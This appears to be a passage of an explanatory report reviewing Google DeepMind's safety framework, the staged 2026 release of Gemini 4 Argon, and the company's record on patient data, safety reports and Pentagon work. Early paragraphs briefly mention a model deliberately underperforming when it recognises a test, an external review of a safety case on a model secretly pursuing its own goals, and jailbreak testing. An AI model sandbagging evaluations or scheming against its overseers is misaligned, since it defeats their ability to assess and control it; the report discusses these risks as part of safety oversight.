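Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced in September 2026, had reached the CCL for cyber attacks or, because of its biological capabilities, the CCL for CBRN harm.

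Because of that doubt, Google could not use the simplest safety argument, that the model was too weak to help an attacker. Low scores would not have been conclusive either, because a model might recognise a test and do badly on purpose. Google considered that possibility in its CBRN assessment.

Google therefore had to rely on safeguards. It trained the model for safety, added protections that operate while it runs, and planned to monitor its use after launch and act against abusive accounts. It then tested how much dangerous activity the safeguards covered and how well they withstood jailbreaks, for both cyber attacks and chemical and biological harm. Google argued in its safety cases that the remaining risk was acceptable, and released the model.

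Google released Argon in stages. On 30 September it withheld the model from the public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The first users were vetted cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program. According to Kovacs's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026), they could use it without the usual guardrails. Google said the model had already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use around the world. A wider release followed on 13 October.

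Giving defenders a head start is a sensible use of a model that is good at finding flaws. It also fits the framework, under which a small, private release can count as less risky than a public one. But if the model's guardrails are removed, safety depends mostly on choosing trustworthy users and keeping their accounts secure.

Google also reported independent testing of Argon for CBRN harm, cyber attacks and manipulation. Such testing is more convincing when readers know who did it. In a review of the Gemini 3 model card and safety report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Google had not named its outside testers. He argued that known testers could at least confirm the basic facts at release, even if their full reports took longer.

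Outsiders can also check the argument itself. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined Google's earlier case that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. They looked for evidence against Google's claims and developed three counter-arguments in detail. This is useful because a company that wants to release a model has little reason to look hard for the strongest arguments against releasing it. Google's rules allow it to involve outsiders but don't require a review like this before release.

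Google also assessed Argon against the stealth and situational awareness TCL, as part of a wider study of whether people could lose control of the model.

### Is AI already speeding up Google's research?

For the two AI research thresholds, Google can look at test scores and also at whether its own research is speeding up. It can do this because it doesn't expect any outside group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, whereas with misuse it has to assume that attackers may try harder than its own testers to get dangerous help from a model. Data on the speed of its research is more direct evidence than a test score, but outsiders depend on Google to share it.

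The acceleration CCL is also unusual because a model reaches it only once AI progress has already become substantially faster than in the past, so any useful warning has to come from the alert threshold. Google doesn't say how much faster progress must be to meet the CCL.

In October 2026 Google reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It found that AI was automating some parts of the work but people were still involved.

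The following month Kavukcuoglu gave AI much more credit. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He also credited it for the faster launch schedule and stressed that people would continue to oversee the process, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

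Both statements could be true. Three of those models came out after the October report, and research may have sped up in the meantime. AI could also be doing much of the work while overall progress stays on trend, if each advance is harder to make than the last.

Each account also serves the interests of whoever gives it. The head of a laboratory in a close race benefits from telling a newspaper that its AI is improving itself, while Google's safety assessors work for a company that would face stricter requirements if they found that a model had crossed the threshold. The finding that people are still involved doesn't settle the question, because a task that still needs a person might now take ten minutes instead of a day. Four releases in five weeks don't settle it either, because a company can release several variants of a model without making faster progress in AI.

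If progress has accelerated substantially, Google's framework recommends level 3 security and requires a safety case before the company uses the model to automate more of its research. Google could help determine whether progress has accelerated that much by repeating its October assessment for the newer models and publishing the results.

### Where the rules leave room

Rivals' weaker safeguards can help Google justify weaker safeguards of its own. When Google assesses the remaining risk of misuse, it may take into account that another company already offers a similarly capable model with less protection. Google reasons that its own release would add little risk because an attacker could use the other model instead. This reasoning is fair for a single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Shah and colleagues warned of such a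 race to the bottom.

A similar exception applies to security, including for the AI research CCLs, so the levels in the table are closer to advice than to firm requirements. Google may accept less than the recommended level if its protection matches what others apply to comparable models, or if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

Google also doesn't define "significant" or "severe" harm. The distinction matters because a model that reaches a CCL needs a safety case, while one that reaches only a TCL needs a lighter assessment. The framework leaves unclear whether a biological attack that killed a hundred people would count as significant or severe. Google has good reason to avoid false precision. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, it called its estimates of CBRN harm "highly uncertain" because there is so little data. But even a rough range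 of deaths or economic damage would give outsiders something to check its decisions against.

Google also decides for itself whether its models are safe enough to release. It requires internal approval before releasing a model that has reached a CCL or TCL, which is, in principle, a real check. But the framework's governance section is one short paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews without naming anyone who can block a release or mentioning the two internal safety councils. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter review, praises the TCLs and the higher security standard but calls the governance section "thin" and criticises the limited external accountability.

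In August 2026, news emerged that Google was moving a 90-person AI responsibility team out of Google DeepMind. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, reports that the team assesses Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, and was joining the division that handles public policy and relations with governments. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes fears that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats. The move could also distance the team somewhat from the people who have to deliver Gemini on time, but its new division has an interest in how Google looks to governments.

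The framework gives governments only a limited role as a check. Google "aims" to share information with them if a model has reached a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. If Google decides its safeguards have dealt with the risk, this provision doesn't apply.

Google replies to some of these criticisms that certain precautions help society only if all the relevant developers adopt them. It argues this most strongly for level 4 security, which it says the whole field must adopt. The argument works well for theft and misuse, because an attacker can look for the least protected model. Some groundwork for common standards exists. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

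The argument is much weaker for a misaligned model working inside Google, because the company's own safeguards would reduce the danger whatever its rivals did. Google also doesn't need anyone else's agreement to define severe harm or to name the person who can stop a release.

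## Has Google DeepMind kept its promises?

Google's framework leaves most of the important decisions to Google, so how far outsiders can rely on it depends partly on how well the company has kept earlier promises. It has made public promises about patient data, safety reports and military work, and its AI leaders have warned for years about the dangers of moving too fast. Its record is worst on military work, where it withdrew its limits and later let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". On patient data and safety reports, Google can argue that it kept to the exact wording of its promises, but people who read them in the ordinary sense had reason to feel misled.

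### Patient data

DeepMind built an app called Streams with the Royal Free, an NHS trust that runs hospitals in London. The app alerted staff when a patient's test results suggested acute kidney injury. In July 2016 Suleyman, who led the work, wrote that DeepMind operated autonomously from Google and would never link patient data to Google accounts, products or services.

The separation was less complete than that suggested. The Royal Free signed its agreement of 30 September 2015 with Google UK Limited, an affiliate of DeepMind, according to the National Law Review's *ICO Rules UK Hospital-DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply* (2017). The trust gave DeepMind partial records of about 1.6 million patients to process. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. The ICO's *Royal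 Free* (2017) lists several failings, including that the trust had not adequately told patients it would use their data in the test.

The ICO faulted the trust rather than DeepMind because the trust was legally responsible for the records, while DeepMind processed them on its behalf. The trust had to establish a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would meet its duty of confidence to patients in future trials, assess the effects on privacy and commission an audit that the ICO could publish. The ICO imposed no fine. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017), it probably could not have, because the law allowed fines only for failures likely to cause substantial damage or distress.

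In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google itself. It also disbanded the panel of outside reviewers it had appointed to scrutinise its health work.

Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advised the government on health data, criticised the original sharing in a letter that leaked in May 2017 (Mobile Marketing Magazine, *NHS and Google DeepMind broke privacy laws with Streams trial*, 2017). Her main argument was that the trust could not rely on the consent patients imply when they seek care, because testing an app is not part of that care. Julia Powles, a legal scholar who had studied the agreement, called the 2018 transfer "trust demolition".

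DeepMind accepted much of the criticism in 2017. It admitted that it had thought of Streams as a tool for clinicians and had neglected patients and the public, and it added, "We got that wrong, and need to do better." It gave a narrower answer in 2018, arguing that the hospitals still controlled the data and that the move to Google did not change that.

Nobody has shown that Google linked the records to its accounts or products, so DeepMind appears to have kept its literal promise. The audit later found the Royal Free's use of Streams lawful. Hospitals had to agree to new contracts with Google, and one, in Yeovil, declined. But the autonomy that Suleyman had offered as reassurance lasted little more than two years, and patients had no say when it ended.

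### Safety reports

In July 2023, Google and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", which meant models more powerful overall than any then available. The reports were supposed to include safety evaluations, with tests for dangerous capabilities where these could be disclosed responsibly. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Google and 15 other companies promised to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of their safety measures. The promise excluded information that would increase risk, or that was commercially sensitive "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

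Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and made it free to the public within days. It did not publish a model card until 16 April, 22 days after the release, and that card had little detail. Google published a fuller version on 28 April.

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, called the first card sparse and complained that it had come weeks after the public got the model. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They included Beeban Kidron, a campaigner for children's rights online, and Des Browne, a former defence secretary. The signatories warned that the release set "a dangerous precedent" and wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it.

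Google said in April that it considered the model an experimental release. In August it told Time that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those it made in Seoul, and that outside testers, among them the British government's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5.

The "experimental" defence is weak, because the White House commitment covers public releases and anyone could use this model. Google has a better defence in that neither text sets a deadline. That makes a breach hard to prove, but a safety report is much less useful if it arrives after millions of people have started using the model. The Seoul wording is even looser, and the parliamentarians' accusation depends on interpreting "public transparency" as a duty to publish at release.

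Google has since done better. It published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day of release in November 2025, along with a separate report on its framework tests. It also produced a dedicated safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. But a promise to report on public releases doesn't cover the period in Argon's staged launch when only vetted users had the model.

### Military work

Google's oldest promise about military work dates from 2014, when it bought DeepMind. Hassabis has described the terms as "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Alex Turner, a research scientist at the laboratory until June 2026, quotes this statement in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

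Google added public promises in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 3,100 signed a letter against it and at least a dozen resigned, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Google let the contract lapse. In its new AI Principles, it ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". DeepMind, Hassabis and Dean also signed a pledge that year to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

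On 4 February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis and Manyika announced the change in a post, citing a "complex geopolitical landscape" and arguing that democracies should lead in AI. That summer Google won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, as did OpenAI and Anthropic.

The Pentagon then pressed the companies to supply their models for classified work without their usual restrictions. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Google signed a deal for classified work at 4 p.m. on 27 April 2026, according to a person quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Google confirmed to Bloomberg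 that it had amended its Pentagon contract, and that on 1 May the department named it among eight companies with such agreements.

The contract is not public. The best account of its terms comes from The Information, relayed in Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). The contract reportedly says the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without adequate human oversight and control. But Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The limits therefore look more like a statement of intent than a restriction Google could enforce. Google would also find it hard to monitor a model running on classified networks.

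More than 560 employees had published a letter against the deal hours before the news broke, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Turner had sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never replied to Turner. Turner learned of the deal from a group chat late at night and decided to leave.

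More resignations followed. *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reported in June that a Google director had quit over the contracts. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had joined to work on routing power through electricity grids, resigned in October. She objected to the Pentagon deal and to Project Nimbus, through which Google supplies cloud and AI services to the Israeli government and military. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her letter to colleagues: "I no longer believe that our technology will have a net positive impact". *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that the BBC spoke to several other workers who had resigned or were preparing to.

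Google told Reuters that it still supports the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It called providing access to its commercial models on standard industry terms "a responsible approach to supporting national security". Hassabis had defended the earlier revision by saying that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner rightly finds this claim impossible to reconcile with the removal of two bans.

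Google openly withdrew its 2018 principles, so the 2026 contract doesn't break them. Those principles had also never ruled out all military work. But the founders' condition of sale, as Hassabis described it, no longer holds, because Gemini is Google DeepMind's technology and the Pentagon now has it for classified use.

The weapons pledge is harder to judge. No public evidence shows that Gemini controls an autonomous weapon, and Turner's description of the AI as unrestricted goes further than the reported terms. But Google has given up the power to prevent such a use, which is hard to reconcile with a promise not to support it. Turner argues that anyone who signed the pledge should explain why staying at the company is consistent with it, renounce it or resign.

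Turner also challenges Hassabis's general approach to safety. Hassabis told his biographer that he had first wanted guarantees that didn't depend on trust, but had come to prefer building trust and having a seat at the table. Turner replies that Hassabis had that seat and still won no binding limits when it mattered most. He concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse in private, but outsiders have no way to check this.

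Staff have less leverage than they had in 2018. Fortune (2026) contrasts Google's retreat over Maven with its refusal to back down this time. Maven was worth less than $10 million to Google. By 2026, OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and Anthropic had shown what could happen to a company that refused. Google had also dismissed more than 50 employees after the Nimbus protests in 2024, a figure the Future of Life Institute includes in its evidence.

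### Warnings and speed

In May 2023 Hassabis and Legg signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis has since called for international bodies modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. According to the LessWrong post *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, in July 2026 he proposed a standards body within the US government to oversee frontier laboratories. It would be modelled on FINRA, which supervises American brokerage firms.

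Hassabis has also supported a pause, with conditions. The Future of Life Institute notes that the leading companies would stop only if rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. No company offered to go first, and none defined what would start or end a pause. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow development of its most advanced systems. 凤凰网's *又一位研究员发布离职警告* (2026) reports that Altman and Musk supported him, and Axios later counted Hassabis among the supporters.

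Google did not slow down. Its four Gemini 4 releases in October and November came within about two months of Amodei's call. In August, Pichai had told staff that "we have to continue to move fast" in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which also announced Hassabis's new role.

Three former employees, including Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, went public with their worries in September. Kanchwala's *AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All* (2026) takes its headline from a warning by Chughtai, who had worked on safety and alignment and left over the summer. He is still optimistic that people can develop AI safely, and now works at BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that teaches AI safety. Engels, who had recently left the AGI safety team, warned of "immense harm" within five years, according to the Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’*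 (2026).

Robert O'Callahan objected to his own team's work, designing chips to make AI faster and much cheaper, because he had concluded that AI was already advancing too quickly. 凤凰网's *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职* (2026) reports that he considers the risk of disaster from superintelligence probably high enough to make pursuing it in the near future irresponsible, though he doesn't think disaster is certain. He also thinks that the employees who warn about AI are sincere, and has seen no solid evidence that they exaggerate to lift share prices or shut out competitors. Google declined to comment on his departure.

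Three people are a tiny share of the laboratory's staff, and others with the same fears may stay because they think they can do more good there. But Chughtai and Engels had worked on the problem that Google says it can manage.

Hassabis never promised to slow down alone, so he hasn't broken his word by letting Google move fast. His position is also coherent, because if one laboratory stops, its rivals may take the lead. But every company can use the same reasoning to call for restraint without practising it. Google could reduce the conflict between Hassabis's calls for restraint and its own speed by lobbying for the rules he wants. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers instead found the company "largely uncooperative on policy" and saw a gap between Hassabis's public statements and its political conduct.

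The reviewers also accuse Google of voiding a commitment to pause from earlier versions of its framework. This is partly fair. Under the first version, if a model approached a dangerous threshold before safeguards were ready, Google would either put development or deployment on hold or adopt additional protocols. Google therefore never firmly promised to stop, but the original commitment was clearer than its replacement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have also weakened their commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that is eroding before governments have put anything durable in its place.

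### What outside raters think

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, gave Google DeepMind a C in July 2026, or 2.01 on a scale where an A is 4. That put it third of nine companies, well ahead of Meta in fourth. A year earlier, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave it 1.76, a C−. The institute has changed its indicators since then, so the rise may not reflect safer conduct.

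| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B− | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that Google DeepMind answered. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the results across areas. The experts credited Google with expanding its framework and with strong watermarks for AI-generated content. Their criticisms included the use of paid external testers, the lack of a formal audit and complaints of retaliation against staff. They could not tell which internal body, if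 any, can halt a release without the consent of Google's executives.

These grades depend on the raters' values as well as on the evidence. One indicator used in the grading is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence for now, a campaign that the Future of Life Institute itself organised. The panel also includes outspoken critics of the industry, such as David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment published by the institute. A reader who cares mainly about present-day harms or the quality of testing may learn more from the separate grades than from the overall C.

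The raters could not verify what the companies told them and had to assume that official reports were truthful. Companies rarely disclose how much they spend protecting model weights, and safety culture is hard to observe from outside. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, before Hassabis stepped down, before Google moved its responsibility team and before Gemini 4 came out.
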